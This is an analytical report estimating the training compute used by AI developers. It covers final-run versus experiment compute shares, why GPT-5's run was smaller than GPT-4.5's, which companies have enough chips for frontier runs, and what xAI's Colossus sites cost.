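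MiniMax's share depends heavily on the training cost of its video model Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is a lower bound because the total still includes the research that went into Hailuo. Z.ai's share could be too high, since its disclosed spending covers outside computing services but not research on hardware it owns.

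All three figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because their chips are busy most of the time, while experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, final runs that took 10% of the spending would account for about 18% of the FLOP.

Denain and Wu suggest that a follower should need fewer experiments than a leader, which has to try many ideas to find the few that work at scale. A follower can learn the results from publications and rumours, study how the leading models behave, or train its own model on their answers (distillation). Even knowing that something is possible saves some searching. MiniMax fits this explanation, since according to Anthropic it collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models for distillation. But Z.ai was also behind the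 leaders, and its share is close to OpenAI's. With only three companies and such wide error ranges, we can't tell from the data whether the explanation is right.

### OpenAI's final runs as a share of the world's compute

OpenAI's final runs as a share of the world's computing power can be estimated by multiplying three fractions:

OpenAI's share of operating chips × share of its compute used for R&D × final runs' share of R&D compute

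At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million of the 16 million H100e operating, or 11%. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute that year about evenly between R&D and inference. If 10% of the R&D compute went to final training runs, those runs used about 0.55% of all operating compute (11% × 50% × 10%).

The first two inputs come from 2025 and the third from 2024. Using only 2024 figures also gives 0.55%, because OpenAI used a smaller share of the world's operating chips (7.7% at the end of 2024) but R&D made up a larger share of its compute spending (about 74% that year).

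| Inputs | Share of operating chips | R&D share | Final runs' share of R&D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 capacity, 2024 final-run share | 11% | 50% | 10% | 0.55% |
| All from 2024 | 7.7% | 74% | 9.6% | 0.55% |
| 2025, with R&D share from payments to Microsoft | 11% | 62% | 10% | 0.7% |
| 2025, with MiniMax's final-run share | 11% | 50% | 22.6% | 1.2% |

OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, of which $10.6 billion (62%) was for R&D, according to audited accounts reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). The accounts don't show how much of this paid for computing, and OpenAI also rented computing from other companies, but they suggest that an even split between R&D and other uses may understate R&D's share.

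The final-run share is the least certain input for 2025, because it describes an earlier year and OpenAI's R&D budget roughly doubled after that. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its own R&D compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% and AI-driven R&D about 12% in one week of July 2026, but neither category corresponds to final training runs.

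All of OpenAI's final runs together account for 0.55% of the computing power available over a whole year, equivalent to about 87,000 H100e working all year. If OpenAI put all of that computing time into a single 95-day run, the run would occupy about 335,000 H100e, or 2% of the operating chips.

GPT-4.5 also took up a much larger share of OpenAI's chips than of its spending for the year. OpenAI probably had around 200,000 H100e in mid-2024, assuming its total grew at a constant rate between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4.5 would have occupied between a fifth and a half of these for several months, though it accounted for less than a tenth of the year's spending on R&D compute.

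### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, each new generation of OpenAI's models had used far more training compute than the one before. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* puts GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's, which would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The 185 million chip-hours estimated above give the same figure at 30% utilisation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less.

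The main reason was that developers had found a cheaper way to improve models. They had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. From around September 2024, they used new post-training methods to teach models to reason through problems before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could cut the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance about tenfold. In its example, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training achieves what previously took $200 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

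OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that it lacked the time, the training data and the compute for the necessary experiments, which are more expensive on a large model. Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at coding, so OpenAI had reason not to wait. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve. OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, according to *GPT 4.5*.

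Although GPT-5 had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5, Epoch AI thinks it probably took more compute once experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

A much larger run would also have taken chips away from OpenAI's other work. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. The run would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible". The run-size formula supports this. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the run would take 325,000 H100s for 90 days, and at 8-bit precision it would take at least half that number. OpenAI had started the year with 386,000 H100e and needed a large part of them to serve users.

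xAI made a different choice. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly two and a half times as much as GPT-4.5, although xAI had far fewer chips than OpenAI at the end of 2025. According to Transformer, evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked the improved algorithms that its rivals had found through experiments.

Ranking developers by their largest finished training run would have put OpenAI behind xAI in 2025, even though OpenAI probably had more computing power than any other developer that year. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once scaling post-training alone had become too expensive.

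### What a competitor needs

A competitor needs chips for the final run, the experiments that come before it and, if it sells its model, serving users. The central estimate for the largest run of 2026 was 200,000 H100e for 95 days, the same computing time as 52,000 H100e for a year. The table shows how many chips a developer would need to do one such run a year under different assumptions.

| Developer | Final run's share of R&D compute | R&D share of all compute | Chips needed (H100e) |
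|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's proportions | 10% | 50% | about 1 million |
| OpenAI's research, no users | 10% | 100% | 520,000 |
| MiniMax's proportions for research, no users | 22.6% | 100% | 230,000 |
| Only the chips for the run, no users | 26% | 100% | 200,000 |

In the last case, the developer uses its 200,000 chips on the final run for 95 days of the year and on experiments for the other 270. The run then makes up 26% of its R&D compute, only slightly more than at MiniMax. If a follower could work the way MiniMax appears to, it would therefore need hardly any chips beyond those for the run itself, while a developer that works like OpenAI would need five times as many.

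A follower probably could not keep MiniMax's proportions at this scale. MiniMax spent about $32 million on all its final runs, and a method that works on small models may fail on a very large one. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, calls experiments essential before a developer commits to a long run, according to Transformer. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI had to change its training software and connect several clusters. A follower can read about such work, but it still has to make its own systems run reliably.

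Copying also becomes less useful as a follower approaches the leaders. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the rate of software progress as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. By that formula, a company with as much research labour as the leader but a tenth of its R&D compute would improve its methods about 35% as fast. It could make up some of the difference by copying, but only for methods the leader has already found. The 200,000 H100e is therefore a reasonable minimum for matching one large run, and 500,000 is closer to what a company would need to compete on research year after year.

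A government or a company with a rich parent could operate without users, but most developers need the revenue from them. OpenAI made an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 even with revenue of $13.1 billion. Developers also cannot always move chips from serving users to training. Friar writes that OpenAI trains on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper systems. In August 2026, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) presented test results for Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI designed specifically for inference. As developers install more such chips, their total H100e will increasingly overstate the size of the training run they could carry out.

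## Five developers at the frontier and the cloud companies that could join them

At the end of 2025, five developers had enough chips to match the central estimate for the largest run of 2026 (200,000 H100e for 95 days). They were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which SpaceX has since acquired). Epoch AI (2026) believes that no other AI developers had as much computing power in 2025 and 2026. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also own enough chips for such a run, but there is no good evidence that any of them has made one.

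### How many chips each developer uses

The figures below are Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. They cover chips used for research, training and inference, whoever owns them.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% range | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its published power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips, minus other uses |
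| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A rival's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips, minus other uses |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | The size of its data centres |

The SpaceXAI figure is the firmest. It consists of 554,000 H100e at the two Colossus sites in Memphis and about 61,000 elsewhere. A later version of the estimate gives 635,000, because it allows for a one-in-three chance that the next block of chips was already partly running.

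**Anthropic** hasn't published its capacity. Epoch AI bases its estimate on the 1.4 GW that OpenAI attributed to Anthropic in a memo to investors. According to Quartz (2026), the memo presented Anthropic as short of compute, so OpenAI had a reason to choose a low number. About half of the power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver roughly 750 H100e per megawatt, compared with 980 for Anthropic's other chips. The average of about 865 H100e per megawatt gives a total of 1.19 million H100e.

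Anthropic's known sites make this figure plausible, but its spending suggests the figure may be too high. Amazon's campus in Indiana and a second site in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also uses, together held up to 670,000 H100e. Anthropic also rents many Nvidia and Google chips, so a total above 1 million is plausible. But it reportedly spent only $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or 42% of what OpenAI spent, while the memo puts its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Part of the gap could be because Anthropic used cheaper chips or because much of its capacity arrived late in the year.

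The ranges for **Google DeepMind** and **Meta** are wide for a different reason. Their parent companies' chips are fairly easy to count, but neither parent publishes how many of them its AI laboratory gets. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, three-quarters of it in its own TPU chips, and about 3.4 million were probably running. Google's chief financial officer has said that around half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. Some of that half still counts as DeepMind's, because Google Cloud also serves DeepMind's Gemini models to businesses. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

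3.4 million × (0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57%) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Both percentages are largely guesses, with ranges of 20–61% and 40–81%, and the outside evidence doesn't narrow them much. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of all Google's compute. If half goes to Google Cloud, that would leave only 10% for search, advertising and consumer use of Gemini, which seems too little. Alphabet, Google's parent, also reported spending $16.8 billion in 2025 in a category that consists mostly of shared AI research, not far below OpenAI's $19 billion for R&D. Google pays much less per chip than OpenAI does, so DeepMind may well have had more research compute.

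Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which perhaps 1.7 million were running. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI laboratory had 52% of these, with a range of 33–81%, plus about 90,000 rented H100e. The evidence for this split is thin, and some of it comes from a podcast on which analysts guessed offhand that 50–60% of Meta's chips ran recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

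These systems are worth a lot to both companies. Meta earns more than $200 billion a year from advertising, and it credits better recommendations with much of a 30% rise in the time people spend on Instagram videos. Google also needs chips for search, translation and self-driving cars. Still, a company can take chips from its own products without breaking a contract. Meta had around 800,000 H100e running outside its laboratory, enough for four training runs using 200,000 each.

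### How many record runs each could hold

Dividing each developer's total by 200,000, the central estimate for one run, gives the number of runs it could do at once. The table also gives the number if half the chips are busy serving users. The last column uses the high-end case for 2026, a run that fills a site of 700,000 H100e.

| Developer | Runs of 200,000 H100e, all chips | Runs of 200,000 H100e, half the chips | Runs of 700,000 H100e, half the chips |
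|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8.7 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 7.9 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

Half is a reasonable estimate of the share of OpenAI's compute that goes to research and training. It is probably too low for Anthropic, which spent most of its compute budget that way in 2025. For Meta and SpaceXAI, it is just an assumption.

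For runs of 200,000 H100e, the wide ranges don't affect the count. Even at the bottom of their ranges and with half their chips serving users, Meta and SpaceXAI could each do one such run, leaving Meta 100,000 H100e for experiments and SpaceXAI about 75,000.

Only two developers, OpenAI and DeepMind, could do a run of 700,000 H100e, and both would have to stop most of their experiments for three months. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 700,000 figure describes a site in mid-2026 and the fleets had grown by then. But it shows how much the number of developers depends on the size of the run.

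The table also counts each developer's chips as a single pool, although every developer spreads them over several sites. About 40% of Anthropic's chips were on the Indiana campus, which alone could have supported two training runs of 200,000 chips each at once.

### Growth in 2026

Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). It spent $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to the company's stock-market filing, as reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). That is more than it spent on compute in the whole of 2025.

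Anthropic paid more than 2025 prices, though, because $5.0 billion of the $9.9 billion went on short-term contracts, which it says cost significantly more than its long-term ones. SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 chips (about 280,000 H100e) to Google for $920 million a month, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour. At this price, $5.0 billion would rent about 510,000 H100e for a quarter. The other $4.9 billion would rent 1.1 to 1.9 million at $1.20 to $2 an hour, roughly what Epoch AI assumes developers paid in earlier years. Anthropic would then have used an average of 1.6 to 2.4 million H100e during the quarter.

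This calculation is rough because the bill includes some infrastructure besides chips, but the known additions support the lower end. In May, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, about 280,000 H100e, and the Indiana campus grew by around 200,000 in the first half of the year. Added to the 1.19 million from December, these bring the total to about 1.7 million, not counting any other additions. Anthropic could therefore have used half of its chips to train a model on 700,000 H100e by the autumn.

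Anthropic's SpaceX chips are less suitable for such a run than its other chips. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, put the two companies' agreements at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. From early 2027, either company can end them with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX gave notice near the start of a 95-day run, the lease could end before the run did, so Anthropic would be safer using these chips to serve users.

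SpaceXAI now rents out computing power as well as developing its own models. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at its Memphis sites in mid-2026, and around 1.1 million were left for its own laboratory after it leased out Colossus 1. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.8 million by early 2027. If Anthropic pays about the same price as Google, the agreements signed so far would leave SpaceXAI with around 800,000. That would still be enough for a record training run, but SpaceX would be renting out more than half of its chips.

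OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are also adding compute. OpenAI may reach about 7 million H100e by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI cites forecasts that Anthropic will have as much power capacity as OpenAI by then. Meta signed cloud contracts in 2025 worth about $7–8 billion a year, which would add about 600,000 H100e at 2025 prices. Most of these contracts probably started in 2026. Google expected to give slightly more than half of its compute to Google Cloud in 2026, so DeepMind's share probably didn't rise much, but Google's total compute was growing quickly.

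### Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is about 14.2 million of the 20 million H100e sold. Google owned 5 million and Meta 2.3 million, which leaves 6.9 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Epoch AI lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as the four largest owners, so Oracle must have owned less than Meta. Microsoft and Amazon therefore owned at least 4.6 million between them, more than twenty times what the central-estimate run needs.

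Microsoft and Amazon both train their own models. Microsoft AI (2026) describes MAI-Thinking-1, released in June 2026, as competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. The model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. As GPT-5 showed, such scores are weak evidence of the size of a training run. Amazon's models are called Nova. Epoch AI considers the laboratories at Google and Meta much more advanced than those at Microsoft and Amazon, and presumes that they use much more compute. On this evidence, Microsoft is a capable developer, but it is not clear that either company has made a frontier training run.

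Customer contracts explain part of this. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed at least $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic must pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it, but only as the cloud companies deliver it, so a cloud company that kept the chips for itself would give up the income. Microsoft also rents chips from smaller cloud companies to supply its own customers, which suggests that it has few to spare.

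But contracts can't be the whole explanation. A company with 2.3 million H100e that grows as fast as the world's stock adds 200,000 in about a month. Microsoft or Amazon could reserve about a month's worth of new chips for its own laboratory before promising them to anyone.

The cloud companies may not want to train frontier models, because they already profit from other developers' models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own products. OpenAI received only 20% of the revenue until the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, and has received none since. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also hold large investments in Anthropic and sell access to its models. Training a rival model would cost billions of dollars and might only replace one they can already sell.

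This could change. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its suppliers are also competitors and could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reports. If Amazon did so, it might join the frontier developers and leave Anthropic with fewer chips.

Staff are probably the other obstacle, judging by Meta's experience. By late 2024, Meta had a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models. The largest run it disclosed the following year, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used only 32,000, and Meta never released the model. It then spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the head of the data company Scale AI, and hired researchers from its rivals. Microsoft may already have much of the team it needs, but there is less evidence that Amazon does.

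Oracle is further from becoming a frontier developer. It mainly rents out its chips, including to OpenAI, a major tenant, and Epoch AI describes AI laboratories at the other four hyperscalers but not at Oracle. CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, is in a similar position. Its revenue of $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026 would correspond to roughly 370,000 to 610,000 H100e rented at $1.50 to $2.50 an hour each. Microsoft and OpenAI probably accounted for about two-thirds of that revenue.

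### Nesov's count of five

In *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)*, Nesov (2025) argued that only five companies had enough computing power to train frontier models and were also trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). They were the same five as in Epoch AI's estimates. Nesov expected Google and OpenAI to remain in this group in 2026, thought the other three plausibly would, and knew of no other contenders.

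The argument starts from the size of the largest training systems, which was 100,000 H100s in 2024 and 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or about 250,000 H100e, in 2025. For 2026, Nesov took OpenAI's planned site in Abilene, Texas, as the minimum, with 400,000 GB200s (about 1 million H100e) at a cost of $35–45 billion. Building such a site takes at least nine months and installing the chips takes another two or three, so a company that hadn't started by 2025 would be too late for 2026.

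Nesov also pointed to a constraint that H100e totals don't capture. In reinforcement learning, a model must generate a great many answers, and a large model does this slowly unless it fits on one or a few groups of chips joined by very fast links. Google's TPUs and Nvidia's 72-chip racks form large enough groups. Ordinary H100 servers connect only eight chips this way, and Trainium2 groups are not much larger. By this standard, only Google and OpenAI were clearly equipped in 2025.

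One reader asked about Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that had just raised $2 billion. Nesov replied that it would depend on the existing players for compute, and that even if its research succeeded, competitors with more chips might copy the idea before it could build a large enough system.

The count of five has held up well, since no sixth developer outside China is known to have reached the same scale. Nesov's doubts about the weaker three have proved less accurate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026. In September, Epoch AI still ranked Abilene below Anthropic's Indiana campus, which suggests that OpenAI's site was well short of 1 million H100e. The two developers whose 2026 capacity had looked uncertain were using larger sites than the one Nesov chose as the minimum.

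The concern about small groups of chips is harder to check. Trainium2 accounted for about half of Anthropic's power at the end of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported that its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion to more than $30 billion in the following months. But the company also rents TPUs and Nvidia chips, and it may have used those for the work that needs large groups of chips.

Nesov underestimated how much renting lowers the barrier to training a frontier model. Anthropic avoided the wait for construction in mid-2026 by taking over Colossus 1, a finished data centre. At the $4.50 per H100e-hour that Google pays SpaceX, renting 200,000 H100e for 95 days would cost about $2.1 billion, a small fraction of the cost of building Abilene. A newcomer would still have to find an owner willing to lease that many chips together, and pay for years of research as well. But the money needed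 for a single run is closer to $2 billion than to $40 billion.

### The count at the moving frontier

By the central estimate, the moving threshold of one tenth of the largest run is 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 20,000 H100e running for 95 days. The counts below treat this threshold and the record separately because the threshold is much easier to reach. They leave out Chinese companies because Epoch AI doesn't break down China's chips by owner.

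| Criterion | Frontier run (20,000 H100e) | Largest run (200,000 H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Has made one | 4, or 5 with Meta | Unknown |
| Could, with chips it uses | At least 6 | 5 |
| Could, with chips it owns | At least 7 | At least 7 |

OpenAI and SpaceXAI have each made a training run above the threshold, with GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10^26 FLOP and Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26. Anthropic and Google DeepMind almost certainly have too, because they compete with OpenAI for the same customers and a run at the threshold would have taken less than 2% of either one's chips. Meta is a borderline case. Behemoth's 32,000 H100s would have needed about 120 days to reach the threshold at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. If the largest run of 2026 was 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP, GPT-4.5 no longer qualifies and Grok 4 only just does, though OpenAI has probably made larger runs since GPT-4.5.

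The five developers can all match the central estimate with chips they use, while still serving users. Reflection could also reach the lower threshold. It trained Beam on 10,500 GB300 chips, equal to about 26,500 H100e, which could perform 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 95 days, although the Beam run was far smaller. The laboratories at Microsoft and Amazon probably have that many chips too, and many other companies may as well, so the number of organisations that could reach the lower threshold could be much higher than six.

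Seven companies own enough chips to train a frontier model: Google, Meta, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on this list because they rent nearly all their computing power. Several of the seven could only do such a training run by taking chips back from customers who rent them, so adding these companies to the five developers would count many of the same chips twice.

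Chip ownership may also become a less reliable indicator of who can train frontier models. Dina describes a new company, funded by three banks and the investment firm Blackstone, that will buy $63 billion of chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. The company will own enough chips for a record-size training run, though it will be neither an AI developer nor a cloud company.

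## xAI: the cost and speed of entry for a new developer

xAI is the youngest of the five frontier developers. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and by July 2025 it had released Grok 4, the product of the largest known training run, which occupied about 2% of the world's AI chips. It got there by spending about $6 billion on a single site in 2024, when that sum still bought a system as large as any competitor's. A system of the leading size in 2026 costs $35 billion or more. Start-ups can still rent enough chips for a smaller frontier run, but the largest runs are now out of reach for almost any new company.

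### From rented chips to Colossus

xAI released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023. In 2024 it trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle, which Epoch AI estimates would cost $350 million a year at $2 an hour. Meanwhile, it built a data centre of its own, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 stock-market listing, xAI brought the first cluster online in 122 days by using the shell of an existing factory. The prospectus compares this with about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on empty land. The comparison flatters xAI, which didn't have to put up a building.

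The table shows how the Memphis sites grew, by Epoch AI's estimates.

| Date | Chips added | Total at Memphis (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 100,000 H100-generation chips at Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Another 100,000 at Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| By late 2025 | 30,000 newer Blackwell chips at Colossus 1 | 276,000 |
| October 2025 | 110,000 GB200s at Colossus 2 | 554,000 |
| April 2026 | 110,000 GB300s at Colossus 2 | 832,000 |
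| Mid-2026 | More Blackwell chips at Colossus 2 | about 1.4 million |

xAI used Colossus 1 to train Grok 3, the first known model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and then Grok 4. It did this on a small research budget. The AI business that SpaceX later acquired, which includes the social network X, spent $1.2 billion on R&D of all kinds in 2024, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute alone. xAI could use methods that others had already developed and apply them on an unusually large cluster.

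Colossus 2's first cluster came online even faster, in 91 days, but it was only about a quarter of the site's later size. Epoch AI's ranking of data centres by power put Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts of computing equipment in September 2026, the most of any site in the world. That was eleven months after the first cluster came online, so the 91-day figure understates how long it takes to build at this scale.

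### The price of a frontier system

Nesov's *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* priced the largest training system of each year. xAI's spending provides a check on all three figures.

| Year | System | Nesov's price | Price per H100e | What xAI's sites cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $5–7 billion | $50,000–70,000 | $6 billion in 2024, for 100,000 to 167,000 H100e |
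| 2025 | 100,000 GB200s (250,000 H100e) | $7–11 billion | $28,000–44,000 | $12.7 billion in 2025, for about 390,000 H100e |
| 2026 | 400,000 GB200s (1 million H100e) | $35–45 billion | $35,000–45,000 | $48.7 billion in total, for about 1.4 million H100e |

The 2024 figure comes from Epoch AI. The upper chip count includes the part of the second phase that was probably running by December. The 2025 figure is the capital spending of SpaceX's AI business. That spending also covers X and probably some advance payments for 2026, and it works out at about $33,000 per H100e.

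The last figure comes from Epoch AI's model of the whole Memphis campus, which *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) puts at 670,000 chips and 1.29 gigawatts. The figure works out to about $35,000 per H100e, so a system with 1 million H100e would cost about $35 billion, at the bottom of Nesov's range. SpaceX's accounts support this estimate. Capital spending on AI was $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, bringing the total since the start of 2024 to about $26 billion, or about $32,000 for each of the 832,000 H100e running in April.

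Computing power has therefore become cheaper per unit, and the price of a frontier system has risen because the systems have grown so much. Doubling every seven months, the record for computing power at a single site grows 3.3-fold a year, while the compute that a dollar buys grows only about 1.35-fold. The price of the largest system should then grow by

3.3 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 2.4-fold a year

Starting from $6 billion in 2024, this gives about $35 billion in 2026 and about $85 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is close to what Memphis cost per million H100e. Nesov guessed that the system after the 2026 one would cost "maybe" $100 billion. A company that only wanted to match Colossus 1 as of September 2024 could buy 100,000 H100e for about $3.5 billion in 2026.

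### Why power and cooling take so long

The 2024 system's 100,000 H100s drew about 145 megawatts, including the rest of the computing equipment, and could be housed in an old factory or an existing data centre. Nesov points out that H100s could be cooled with air, using equipment many buildings already had. A 2026 system of 400,000 GB200s draws about 840 megawatts before cooling. GB200s come in racks of 72 that need liquid cooling, so the developer has to build pipes, pumps and usually the building itself specifically for them. This is why Nesov allowed about a year to build and equip such a site.

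Securing electricity can take longer than constructing the building. According to SpaceX, American power generation grew by only 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025. SpaceX has an interest in making the problem look serious, because it is promoting data centres in orbit to investors, but a site that needs nearly a gigawatt still has to secure that power. SpaceX installed large batteries at Memphis, and The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* describes its spending on turbines.

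New chips can also cause delays. Overheating racks held up many GB200 installations for months in early 2025, even after cloud companies had received the servers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years. A newcomer therefore has to choose the size of its system a year or more before using it, and by then the record size will have increased.

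### Who paid for it

xAI could not have paid for Colossus out of its own revenue. In 2025, the AI business earned $3.2 billion, including X's advertising, and made an operating loss of $6.4 billion. Leaving out depreciation and payments in shares, it lost $1.2 billion. Adding the $12.7 billion of capital spending gives a gap of about $14 billion, which investors and lenders had to fill. SpaceX, by comparison, had raised a little over $9 billion of equity for rockets and Starlink since 2002.

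In mid-2025, Nesov doubted whether xAI could raise the $30–35 billion it would need that year to have a frontier system in 2026. xAI got the system without spending that much in 2025, because it could add chips in stages and pay for many of them later. But by then it belonged to a much richer company, SpaceX, which had acquired it in February 2026 in exchange for shares. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion, and its debt reached $29.1 billion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. SpaceX went public in June.

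Spending has kept rising since then. SpaceX's finance chief expects capital spending of $35–40 billion in the last quarter of 2026, up from $19.6 billion in the third (Boucher 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*). Some of this goes on rockets and satellites, but the total for three months is about what Nesov's whole 2026 system was supposed to cost.

### Renting Colossus to a competitor

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. The prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), sets the price at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months. That comes to $15 billion a year, or nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg. The companies have since extended the arrangement. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, puts its size at about 325,000 Nvidia chips, and Cape Fear Advisors expects the payments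 to reach $3.1 billion a month. Google's lease, at $920 million a month, began in October.

One explanation is that xAI had built more computing power than its models could use profitably. About 117 million people a month used Grok in March 2026, but the AI business earned only $818 million that quarter, including X's advertising. That is less than $1,500 for each of the 554,000 H100e that were certainly running. Google pays about $9,900 per H100e per quarter. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that AI revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third. Anthropic's original lease alone would account for about half of the third-quarter revenue.

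However, the leases don't prove that the chips were idle. Google pays $4.50 per H100e-hour, about three times the price of three-year contracts in August 2025, and at that price even a developer with plenty of uses for its chips might rent some out. At $35,000 per H100e, Google's payments would cover the cost of the chips it leases in about eleven months, before electricity and staff. (Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* gives a payback time of less than one month for Anthropic's lease, but it uses a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, which almost certainly leaves out the chips.) Colossus 1 is also the older site, and most of its chips are in groups of eight, which are poorly suited to reinforcement learning on very large models. SpaceX therefore gave up less by leasing it than the total in H100e suggests.

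Judging by the history of Grok 5, a shortage of chips probably did not cause xAI's difficulties. 新智元 reports that Musk planned to release the model in the first quarter of 2026, with 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4. It still had not been released in early December. In April, Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. If xAI had put all 220,000 chips there on one run, they could have performed about 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 95 days at 40% utilisation, seven times as much as Grok 4 used. xAI's engineers also spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training and running models. In November, Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

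Musk expects Grok 5 to surpass that model, and it may. So far, xAI's case suggests that a new developer with enough money can carry out one of the largest training runs within two years, but needs more than money to produce one of the best models. Without such a model, a developer has too few paying users to justify its chips, and competitors with more users will pay more for them. SpaceX can still carry out a record training run, and it can eventually take back the leased chips by giving notice, but each new lease adds to the rent it would lose by doing so.

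### Other newcomers

The start-up Safe Superintelligence raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. The $2 billion was a third of what Colossus cost in 2024. At Nesov's 2025 prices, it would buy 45,000 to 71,000 H100e if the company spent nothing on salaries or electricity. The money would go further if the company rented chips instead. A record run would cost $2.1 billion at Google's price of $4.50 per H100e-hour, but $0.9 billion at $2 an hour.

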